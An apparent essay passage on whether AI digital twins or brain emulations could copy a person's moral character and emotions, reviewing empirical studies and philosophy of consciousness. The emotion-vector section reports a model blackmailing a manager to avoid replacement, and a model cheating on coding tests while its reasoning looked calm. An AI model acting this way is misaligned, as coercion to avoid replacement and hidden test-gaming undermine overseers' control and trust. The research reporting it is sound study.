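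The best-known copies come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers revised in 2026 using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on society. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers hid each person's answers to the test questions from the model and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

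The table shows the share of survey answers that each method predicted correctly. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, and the last column divides each result by that figure.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
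| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |

### What normalised accuracy hides

Normalised accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency. If a person gives the same answer to 80% of questions when asked again on another day, and the copy matches 68% of their answers, the score is 68/80 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the copy predicts the person's answers as well as their own answers from another day do. The 2024 version of Park's study reported a score of about 0.85, which sounds as though the copies captured most of each person.

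But a program that gives everyone the most common answer, using no information about the individual, already scores 0.75. From that baseline, the interview brought the copies about half of the way to matching people's own consistency, and the interview and surveys together brought them two thirds of the way. This is real progress in predicting attitudes, though much less than the score of 0.92 makes it seem.

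The score also counts every question equally. Suppose the woman with the wallet answers 100 questions, ten of which are about money she could take without anyone knowing. One copy matches eight of those ten answers and 60 of the other 90. Another matches none of the ten and 68 of the others. Both match 68 answers and score 0.85, but the second has a different attitude to theft.

A copy can even score above 1 by being too steady. Suppose she returns nine wallets out of ten, and her lapses are random. Her behaviour on any two occasions will agree with probability

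0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If a woman returns 90% of the wallets she finds, and her choices on two occasions match 82% of the time, a copy that returns every wallet will agree with her 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy will be 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. It would appear to match her better than she matches herself, even though, unlike her, it never gives in to temptation or has to make amends.

### Opinions are easier to copy than choices

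Park's participants also played five economic games for real money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Because generosity costs the player money, these games are closer than a survey to the situation of finding a wallet.

The interviews did not help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies given only basic demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and copies also given the interview and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The copies tended to play too much like someone maximising their earnings. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for almost everyone and was too generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express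 but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

Other researchers have tested copies on a wider range of questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. Copies made from it matched new answers with 72% accuracy, a normalised score of 0.88. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 1,784 of the same people across 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share misinformation to views on being hired by an algorithm.

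Peng and colleagues scored each copy by how close its answers came to the person's. For example, answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Copies given all 500 answers averaged 0.748, those given only demographic facts 0.746, and those given no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their copies' was 0.20, so the copies poorly predicted who would answer higher or lower than others. The copies' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

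The errors had a moral slant. The copies were more likely than their originals to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They matched their originals less closely when one answer would make a person look better than another, and tended to choose the more respectable answer. They also reproduced a well-known psychological effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to show the same effect, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one. A copy might similarly do well on the trolley problem, which philosophers have written about extensively, but badly on something that happened to the woman recently.

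Newer models and richer information have fixed some of this. In the 2026 revision of Park's study, copies made from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Peng's copies had been closer to the uninformed model than to the person. However, the two studies asked different questions, and Park's survey covers many subjects that people tend to discuss in a life interview. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) still found that richer descriptions of people mostly help models reproduce the average answer to each question. The evidence that someone's opinions can be copied has become stronger since 2024, but there is little sign yet that the same methods capture how generous a person is when they have to give something up.

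### Centaur

Training a model on what people do might work better than training it on what they say about themselves. In *Centaur* (2024), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than theories psychologists had designed for those tasks.

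Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from their earlier ones. After each prediction it receives the person's real choice, so its mistakes do not build up. A copy living its own life would have no such corrections. If it had a 95% chance of making each choice as the original person would, and every wrong choice put it on a different path, the chance that it was still on the person's path after 14 choices would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

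In some tasks, Binz and colleagues let Centaur run on its own choices and reported that it explored its options much as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reported worse results on two tasks that Centaur had trained on. In one, the better option changes partway through, and in some runs Centaur never switched to the new one. In the other, it didn't show the pattern of exploration that the task was meant to measure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's choices shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind them.

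*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. It used Psych-201, the successor to Centaur's dataset and 3.5 times as large. Post-training consistently made models worse at predicting human behaviour, and the gap was wider in newer models. Giving models information about a participant did not improve their predictions of that participant. Most digital twins run on post-trained models, so some of the decency a twin shows may come from post-training rather than from the person.

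### Predicting one person's moral judgements

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models decide moral questions as people do. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In some prompts, they asked the model to imitate a research participant. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did in dilemmas where doing harm would bring about a better result overall.

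In a second experiment with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", whatever the question. A model with this bias might answer no both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about him. People's answers didn't depend on the wording in this way. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit.

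These models are now old, and later ones may not have the same biases. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments about who is to blame still change when the same dilemma is presented differently, mainly in borderline cases. Those are also the cases where decent people differ, so a copy with this fault would be least reliable about what makes one person's morals distinctive.

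Cheung's study compared models with people in general, while *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested predictions about individuals. For about an hour, 46 adults typed answers to an AI interviewer, which asked for concrete stories across ten areas of psychology and quoted each person's own words in follow-up questions. Each person then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to share money or whom to let down. The researchers gave GPT-5 the interviews and had it predict these answers.

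Its accuracy was 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants gave 40.7%. The study was small, but large enough to make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

To find out why predictions failed, Su and colleagues had another AI model examine 453 wrong ones. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. A model that couldn't see the answers found relevant evidence for about half of the choices, but this evidence favoured the option the person chose only 35% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit people's traits but not the policies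 by which they decide.

This fits the case of the woman with the wallet. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that she values honesty and worries about money, but the interviewer still wouldn't know which would matter more to her on an empty street when the rent is due.

Examples of a person's moral judgements seem to be more useful than self-descriptions. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) modelled people who had labelled short texts according to moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. A model that learned each person's labelling habits scored 72.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, against 62.6 for a model that treated everyone alike. Labelling a text is far easier than resisting temptation, but the result suggests builders should collect many decisions of the kind they want to predict instead of asking people to describe themselves.

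### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A behaviour-based copy contains no model of the woman's amygdala or hypothalamus. It might still contain something that functions like guilt, since a language model has to predict what guilty people write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for things that function like emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

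They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of that emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. As the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, although only the number in the message changed. The researchers also added vectors to the model's internal activity, which they called steering. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely.

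Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model manages a fictional company's email. It reads that a manager plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. A moderate amount of "anger" had the same effect, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage over the manager.

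In another test, the model had to write programs to meet impossible requirements. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. When "desperate" led the model to cheat, its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed, so someone reading only the text would have noticed nothing unusual.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), by other researchers, identified emotion vectors in two small models from other developers. These vectors also differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Together, these experiments are good evidence that emotion concepts inside a language model help to cause its behaviour, and in that limited sense function as emotions do.

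The steering results do not establish that the model feels anything, as Anthropic acknowledges. The same vectors become active when the model writes about a fictional character's despair, and a novelist can write such a scene without despairing. Steering is also artificial, because it can push the activity further than any ordinary conversation would.

The emotion vectors also function differently from emotions in animals and people. In mice, aggression lasts because neural activity persists after the intruder has gone. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional activity of this kind for the character that Claude plays. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is writing at that moment, though the model can look back at earlier text to recover the mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions reorganise attention,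 motivation and the speed of decisions, which the vectors do not seem to do.

Emotions can also shift a model's moral judgement in the wrong direction. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers added emotions to moral scenarios and asked seven models how acceptable the behaviour was. Adding remorse made the models judge the behaviour more acceptable, but human judges showed no such systematic shifts. A copy of the woman that felt guilty, in this functional sense, might therefore become more lenient about what it had done.

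Even if guilt worked properly in the model, the model would have learned it as a general concept from millions of writers. The interview would provide information about what the woman has done and believes, but not how strongly guilt moves her. The copy would be like an emulation of her cortex with a standard hypothalamus and brainstem. Nobody seems to have tested whether the emotion vectors in a digital twin rise and fall as the original person's emotions do.

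### A new situation, a temptation and several years

Suppose the woman finds a stranger's phone, unlocked and open at his bank account. A behaviour-based copy has no record of her doing anything like this, so it would combine her stated values with what people in general would do. It would probably be right if her reaction were typical. A good emulation wouldn't need such a record, because seeing the phone would set off the same processes that produced her reaction to the wallet. But if its builders hadn't measured her brain chemistry and had used typical values instead, it too would behave partly like an average person.

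A person's response to temptation is harder to copy from interviews. A digital twin made from a conversation with EVR, the accountant with ventromedial damage, would learn from his sensible answers but not from his ruinous decisions, so it might well behave better than he did. An accurate emulation of EVR would reproduce the damage as well as the sensible answers. Most people have a milder gap between what they say and what they do, because they describe their choices when they are calm and want to make a good impression.

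Builders could tell a behaviour-based copy that its rent is due, or strengthen something like the "desperate" vector until the copy gave in as often as she does. The blackmail experiment shows that an internal state can push a language model into behaviour it usually avoids. But the builders would need to know how often she gives in and under what pressure. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) points to research in which language models' decisions diverge from the moral positions they state, so the builders could not find this out by asking the copy either.

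Over several years, a digital twin of a woman would usually behave like a frozen emulation with a diary, because its internal settings stay the same and it changes only when its operators add new events to the text it reads. If they added that her mother had died, it would respond as it predicted a person like her would. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) considers a person's present dispositions and memories fairly easy to copy, but considers the way events change them hard to copy. A two-hour interview shows very little of how someone changes. Decades of letters or repeated interviews would show more, but they would still come from one life and would not show how she would have reacted to events that never happened.

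Brunet also conjectures that a copy will gradually stop behaving like a person if it knows that its operators can reset it. People learn caution and take promises seriously because their mistakes are permanent, so a copy whose mistakes can be undone may do neither. He presents this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. It would apply equally to an emulation that its operator restored from a saved state every night.

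### Could behaviour be enough?

The best argument for behaviour-based copies is that we learn about anyone's character from their behaviour. The woman's husband has never seen her neurons, yet he can probably predict what she would do with a wallet. Brunet builds on this point by setting consciousness aside and measuring sameness by whether a judge can tell the copy from the original. A hidden difference then matters only if it eventually affects what the copy does. By this measure, passing as the woman for a year with her husband would count for much more than passing for ten minutes with a stranger.

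The emotion vectors offer some further support. They developed without anyone programming them, because representing emotions helped a model predict text. A model trained on enough of one person's behaviour might similarly develop internal causes of behaviour like that person's. If a copy did what the person would do in every possible situation, including when it was tired, desperate and alone, it would be hard to say which of the person's tendencies to act it lacked.

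No one can observe every possible situation, though, and different motives can produce the same record. Suppose we want to know whether she returns wallets because she cares about their owners (C) or because she fears being caught (F). Each observation changes the odds between the two explanations according to how well they predicted it:

new odds of C to F = old odds × (chance of the observation if C is true / chance of it if F is true)

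If other people are watching, she might return a wallet 95% of the time whether she cares or is only afraid. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so we learn nothing about her motive even from a hundred returned wallets. If she is certain that she is alone, she might return the wallet 90% of the time if she cares and 20% if she is only afraid. One returned wallet then multiplies the odds that she cares by 4.5, and two multiply them by about 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why more data of the same kind may not help. To copy her motive, we need observations from situations where the possible motives lead to different behaviour.

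An accurate emulation would avoid this problem because the builders would have copied the circuits that contain her motive, whichever it is. They would not need to have seen her alone with a wallet, or to know which motive she has. This is the main reason to expect an emulation to generalise better than a digital twin, but it is an inference, since nobody has emulated a person and made the comparison. A poor emulation could easily do worse, because Peng's copies at least behaved like reasonable people, and an emulation with badly wrong chemistry might not behave like a person at all.

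A behaviour-based copy is already useful for ordinary purposes, such as predicting how the woman would vote or what she would say about stealing, and it will probably improve. To copy her honesty as well, its builders would need to know what she did when she was tempted and thought nobody would find out. Those are the occasions she is least likely to have recorded or to mention in an interview.

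## Must a copy feel emotions to have the original's moral character?

Suppose the builders' emulation of the woman succeeds where a digital twin fails. Alone on an empty street with the rent due, it returns a wallet as often as she would. When it keeps 50 euros, it sleeps badly, tells its husband that it is ashamed, and two days later pushes an envelope through the old man's door. Arguments that would have changed her mind also change the copy's.

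Even so, the copy might feel nothing. It would then have all the effects of guilt without the feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether this could happen, and about whether such a copy would lack any part of her moral character.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that the copy would feel what she felt is in Chalmers's (1995) *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) He describes a system by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on each other and on outside input. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they match in all of these, in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers claims that isomorphs have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

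He argues by assuming the opposite and looking for absurd consequences. Applied to the woman, the argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that an isomorph of her made of silicon chips feels nothing.
2. Replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals exactly as the neuron did. Then replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons are left.
3. Each chip does its neuron's job, so her behaviour never changes. At every stage, she says she feels terrible about the 50 euros.
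4. She feels guilt at the start and, by assumption, nothing at the end. Her guilt must therefore vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
5. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron among 86 billion would make the difference between vivid guilt and none. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature that jumps like this.
6. If it faded, then halfway through she would feel only a slight unease while sincerely insisting that she was wretched. She would be awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything she felt.
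7. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so her feelings most likely remain throughout, and the assumption is false.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a conclusive proof. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) extends it to a case in which tiny devices learn what each neuron does, replace it and send its work by radio to a computer. He expects that most people would stop doubting once friends with partly replaced brains were behaving normally. That is a good prediction of what people would believe, but the friends would behave normally even if the doubts were justified.

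### Where the argument could fail

Some philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that anything except a neuron could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers can reply that his claim is only about true isomorphs, so it could still be true even if nobody can build one. But that restriction makes his argument much less useful to people building real copies. An emulation without neuropeptides is not an isomorph of the woman, so the argument can't be used to determine what it would feel.

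Another weak point is the premise that a rational person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. People with Anton syndrome are blind and insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas a half-replaced person reasons as well as ever. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), the philosopher Ned Block objects that her introspection would be failing completely, which looks like an impairment, and that Chalmers can't rule this out just because her functional organisation is normal. The premise also seems weaker for emotions than for the bright colours and loud noises in Chalmers's example, since someone can be irritable all afternoon and not realise it until her husband mentions it.

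Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that "brain" is a vague word. If people gradually replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some point it becomes unclear whether they still have a bronze of Aristotle, but they never have a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, midway through the replacement of the woman's brain, it would be unclear whether she was having her original experience, but it would never be true that she was having a fainter one. So nobody who was definitely conscious would be wrong about how she felt.

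He also defends the idea that experience could disappear suddenly. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the socks it describes stay equally bright until the writing is no longer legible. Likewise, the content of her guilt might stay the same until the physical activity carrying it no longer counted as an experience.

Mogensen's reply depends on consciousness having borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also depends on experience being a single whole. Suppose surgeons first replaced only her neurons involved in guilt. If she lost her guilt but went on seeing and hearing, she would be a conscious person with a large, unnoticed gap in her experience, which Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen has to say that the remaining parts have no experience of their own, and that she keeps or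 loses all of it together. His reply shows that someone who already believes consciousness requires living tissue can consistently go on believing it, but it gives others little reason to adopt that belief.

### Searle's storm

John Searle thought that simulating a process does not produce its effects. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason why a model of a brain should produce feelings. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who doesn't know Chinese operating the valves in a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argued that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the neurons' firing but lack the brain's power to cause mental states.

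Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts affect each other. The rainstorm example therefore can't show that a simulated brain would lack consciousness unless we know that consciousness is more like wetness than like computing. Chalmers thinks it is more like computing, based on his argument from gradual replacement. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce feelings either, so our failure to see how silicon could do it is poor evidence that it can't.

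In Searle's account of gradual replacement, the woman might find her feelings shrinking as the chips spread, while she lost control of her speech. She would want to shout that she no longer felt guilty, and would hear herself apologising instead. Chalmers replies that a new wish to shout would need some physical basis, when her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. This convincingly shows that she couldn't notice her feelings shrinking, as Searle imagines, but it doesn't rule out that she would lose them without noticing.

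### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Tononi starts from the claim that every experience is a unified whole and looks for physical systems that are unified in a corresponding way. A system has integrated information if the state of the whole carries more information about the system's past and future than the states of its parts do separately.

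Take two switches, A and B, each on or off, and suppose that all combinations are equally likely. At every step, each switch takes the other's previous position. If we know both positions now, we know both positions next, which is 2 bits of information. If we know only A's position, we learn nothing about where A will be next, because that depends on B. The same is true of B. In an early, simplified version of the measure,

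integrated information = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

If each switch instead keeps its own position, the whole still gives 2 bits, but each switch alone now gives 1:

integrated information = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

The current theory is much more complicated, but feedback between parts still matters. The brain has a lot of feedback, so Tononi expects it to have a high value of Φ (phi), the theory's main quantity. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) explains why a conventional computer should have very little. Whatever program is running, each transistor responds to only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so the computer breaks up into many small units with low Φ. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". In *Dissociating Artificial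 Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues worked through small examples in which a simple computer reproduced everything another system did but, according to IIT, not its experience.

Under IIT, silicon could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. IIT might therefore be compatible with Chalmers's view of a brain in which a suitable chip replaced each neuron and was wired to its neighbours. It would not be compatible with that view if an ordinary computer did the chips' processing. If IIT is right, a company that wanted its copies to feel could run the same emulation on hardware with a causal structure similar enough to a brain's.

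IIT's claim that an emulation would not be conscious is an extrapolation from toy examples. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to the theory, point out in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The best experimental support for IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response is simple and stays local, while in waking people it is more varied and spreads further. Barrett and colleagues think these results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably other theories too. A perfect emulation would also give the waking response to a simulated pulse, so the test would class it as conscious even though IIT, applied to the hardware, implies that it is not.

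Shanahan challenges integrated information theory (IIT) with a thought experiment about its inventor, Giulio Tononi. Someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons until a computer does all their work. This "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and still insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his own head, he has to reject the scan, deny his own consciousness or accept that a simulated brain can be conscious. Shanahan thinks he would have to choose the last option. Shanahan then imagines offering the real Tononi $10,000 to spend a while as the digital twin, be tortured, and return to his biological brain with no memory of it. According to IIT, nobody would suffer, but Shanahan doubts that any supporter of the theory would take the offer.

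A refusal would prove little, since someone 95% sure of IIT would still be unwise to accept a 5% chance of torture for $10,000. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi did not measure his own Φ before announcing that he was conscious, and his twin makes the same announcement through a matching chain of causes. So if IIT is right, the woman and her copy both say "I feel terrible" for corresponding reasons, but only she is telling the truth. We could not tell from the copy's statements whether it has feelings.

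### Would unfelt guilt be a moral defect?

If the copy feels nothing, sentimentalists, who think morality rests on emotion, seem the most likely to deny that it has the original's moral character. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we feel morality more than we judge it. He thought that we discover what makes a murder wicked by noticing our own disapproval, not by examining the facts. On this view, the copy could repeat the woman's verdict on theft without making a moral judgement of its own. But Hume also thought that virtues are qualities of mind that observers approve of, and the neighbours might well approve of the copy's honesty, though they might approve less if they learned that it had never felt kindness.

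The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a modern sentimentalist, holds in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that to believe stealing is wrong is to be disposed to have emotions such as guilt when we steal and anger when others do. In *Are Emotions Feelings?* (2005), he defends a version of William James's bodily view of emotion and argues that the brain can perceive the body unconsciously. If he is right, an unfeeling copy whose brain registered its simulated stomach tightening might still have guilt, and might therefore believe that stealing is wrong. This assumes that a simulated stomach can stand in for a real one, which Prinz might not accept.

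Prinz argues separately that morality does not need empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it, and we tend to empathise more with people who are close or similar to us. People can make moral judgments through guilt and anger instead. On this account, a copy that could no longer share the old man's distress but still felt guilty about taking his money could be a competent moral judge. It would not be a faithful copy of the woman, because the thought of him searching his coat was one of her reasons for returning the wallet.

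Rationalists base morality on reasons that anyone can recognise, whatever they feel. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man whose grief has left him without sympathy for others but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks this gives his act genuine moral worth. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* argues that some people can therefore be virtuous by Kant's standard but not by Aristotle's, which also requires the right feelings. It discusses a friend who visits you in hospital only because it is the right thing to do. Most of us would rather have a friend who wanted to come, but the visit still has some value.

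An unfeeling copy that returned the wallet because the money belonged to the old man would seem to qualify too. Kant himself might have hesitated to agree, since he says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. Dineen (2018) notes in *Kant, Emotion and Autism* that modern Kantians often defend a place for the emotions in his theory.

### Autism and psychopathy

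Psychologists can't study people who have guilt without feeling it, so philosophers have looked for the nearest human evidence. Many of them explain psychopaths' amoral behaviour by a lack of empathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett objected that psychologists also attribute a lack of empathy to autistic people, who often have a strong sense of duty and concern for others. She concluded that the core of moral motivation is a concern to act on reasons, a view closer to Kant's than to Hume's.

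*Autism and Sociopathy*, a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, offers two other explanations for the contrast. Autistic people and psychopaths may understand morality equally well, but autistic people may be more motivated to follow its rules. Or psychopaths may not fully grasp the difference between a moral rule, such as the one against hitting people, and a convention, such as a dress code. The handout adds that people may be unable to grasp this difference unless they are already motivated by morality, in which case understanding and motivation can't be separated so neatly.

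"Empathy" also covers both recognizing what others feel and caring about it. Autistic people often have trouble recognizing what someone else is feeling, but many care a great deal once they know. Psychopaths are often good at recognizing it but don't care. If this is right, a sentimentalist can explain the contrast as easily as Kennett can.

Comparing autistic people with psychopaths may show that someone can be moral with little of one kind of empathy. It can't show whether a copy could be moral with no feelings at all, because people in both groups are conscious and autistic people can feel guilt intensely.

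Being unable to feel guilt also doesn't make the unfeeling copy a psychopath. Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that psychopaths reason well about how to get what they want but respond poorly to moral reasons. The copy responds to moral reasons exactly as the woman does, and it sends the money back.

### Could anything want without feeling?

Mandelbaum questions whether the unfeeling copy is possible. In *Everything and More*, he suggests that wanting something may partly consist in feeling a certain way. An upload without feelings might then have no desires, and so no reason to do anything. On many theories, a system without desires could not have beliefs either. Mandelbaum compares such uploads to giant calculators that nobody would know how to control.

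This is a serious worry about an emulation that leaves out whatever produces feelings, if those same processes also move people to act. The copy would then sit in front of the wallet and do nothing, and its failure to act would be obvious. But the copy in this section posts the envelope, so something in it must cause that action, as her desire to make amends did in her. Mandelbaum could refuse to call that a desire, but the old man would still get his money.

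Chalmers recalls Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but not what it is like to see red. Similarly, a copy that had never felt anything might not know what distress is like. It could still predict that the old man would be upset and go out of its way to prevent it. But if pity includes knowing what being upset is like, the copy would lack pity, even though it treated him as kindly as the original would have.

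### Three ways to lose guilt

The copy's guilt could differ from the woman's in several ways, and only some of them would leave evidence.

| What the copy loses | After it keeps 50 euros | What could reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Part of what guilt does | It says it is sorry and never sends the money back | Its conduct, or a comparison with recordings of her brain |
| The feeling, with all the functions intact | It sleeps badly, sends the money back and feels nothing | Only a well-supported theory of consciousness |
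| The particular way guilt felt to her | It sleeps badly, sends the money back and feels something else | Only a theory that also predicts what each state feels like |

Patients with frontotemporal dementia who claim remorse but make no amends are missing a function, and tests can find such a loss in a copy if they put it in the right situations. By contrast, a perfect isomorph with unfelt guilt would pass every behavioural test that the woman would, and its simulated neurons would fire as hers did. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this problem to argue against integrated information theory (IIT). A network without feedback can give the same outputs as one with feedback, so if people's reports and behaviour are our only evidence, no experiment can show that feedback itself makes the difference to consciousness.

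Chalmers also argues that her feelings could not differ without her noticing. Suppose her guilt would feel quite different if her whole brain were silicon. If surgeons replaced her brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the feeling enough that she should notice. Surgeons could instead install the chips for that tenth alongside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would turn her guilt into a different feeling and back again. She would never notice, even if she were paying full attention, because the two circuits do the same job. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe.

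Chalmers once considered the "dancing qualia" argument stronger than the "fading qualia" argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the latter. Performing the dancing qualia experiment would not settle the question, because the subject would report no change whether or not her experience changed.

Guilt may be harder to alter unnoticed than the color experience in Chalmers's example, which switches from red to blue. Much of how guilt feels seems tied to what it does. It is unpleasant and pulls the mind back to what one has done. It is hard to imagine a delightful feeling keeping the copy awake for two nights and sending it out with an envelope. If an isomorph's guilt did differ from hers, the difference might be subtle, as one person's dread may differ slightly from another's. This is conjecture, and nobody knows how to compare feelings that finely even between two living people.

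### When conduct and feeling go together

The claim that a copy would behave as the original did is separate from the claim that it would feel as the original did. By Chalmers's principle, a copy that matched the brain's inner organisation as well as its behaviour would also have the original's feelings. Mandelbaum points out that two leading theories of consciousness also support the view that an emulation would be conscious. According to the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about that state. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. An accurate emulation would reproduce both arrangements.

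Searle's view, IIT and theories that require living tissue all allow that a copy on an ordinary computer could keep every promise the woman would have kept and feel nothing about any of them. None of these positions has won general agreement. A behaviour-based copy matches only what she does, so even Chalmers's principle gives no reason to think that it feels anything.

According to Prinz's theory and many readings of Kant, an unfeeling copy would keep all or most of the woman's moral character, but not according to Hume's account of moral judgement or Aristotle's account of virtue. Here, a moral disposition means a tendency to feel as well as to judge and act, so a copy without feelings would keep only part of hers, though it would be the part that other people depend on. The builders could test whether the copy would return a wallet, but their answer to whether it would mind keeping one,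 as she would, would depend on which theory of consciousness they accepted.

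## How could a copy's emotions and values be checked against the original's?

Builders would have to record the original person's emotional reactions and moral choices before scanning, because scanning destroys the brain. Afterwards, they could compare the copy only with those records. They couldn't ask the original another question or test their reaction to a new temptation.

Testers would also need to know how consistent the original person was. If she gave different answers to the same moral question on different days, a disagreement between her and the copy might not show that the copy was inaccurate.

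### Linssen and Koene's proposal

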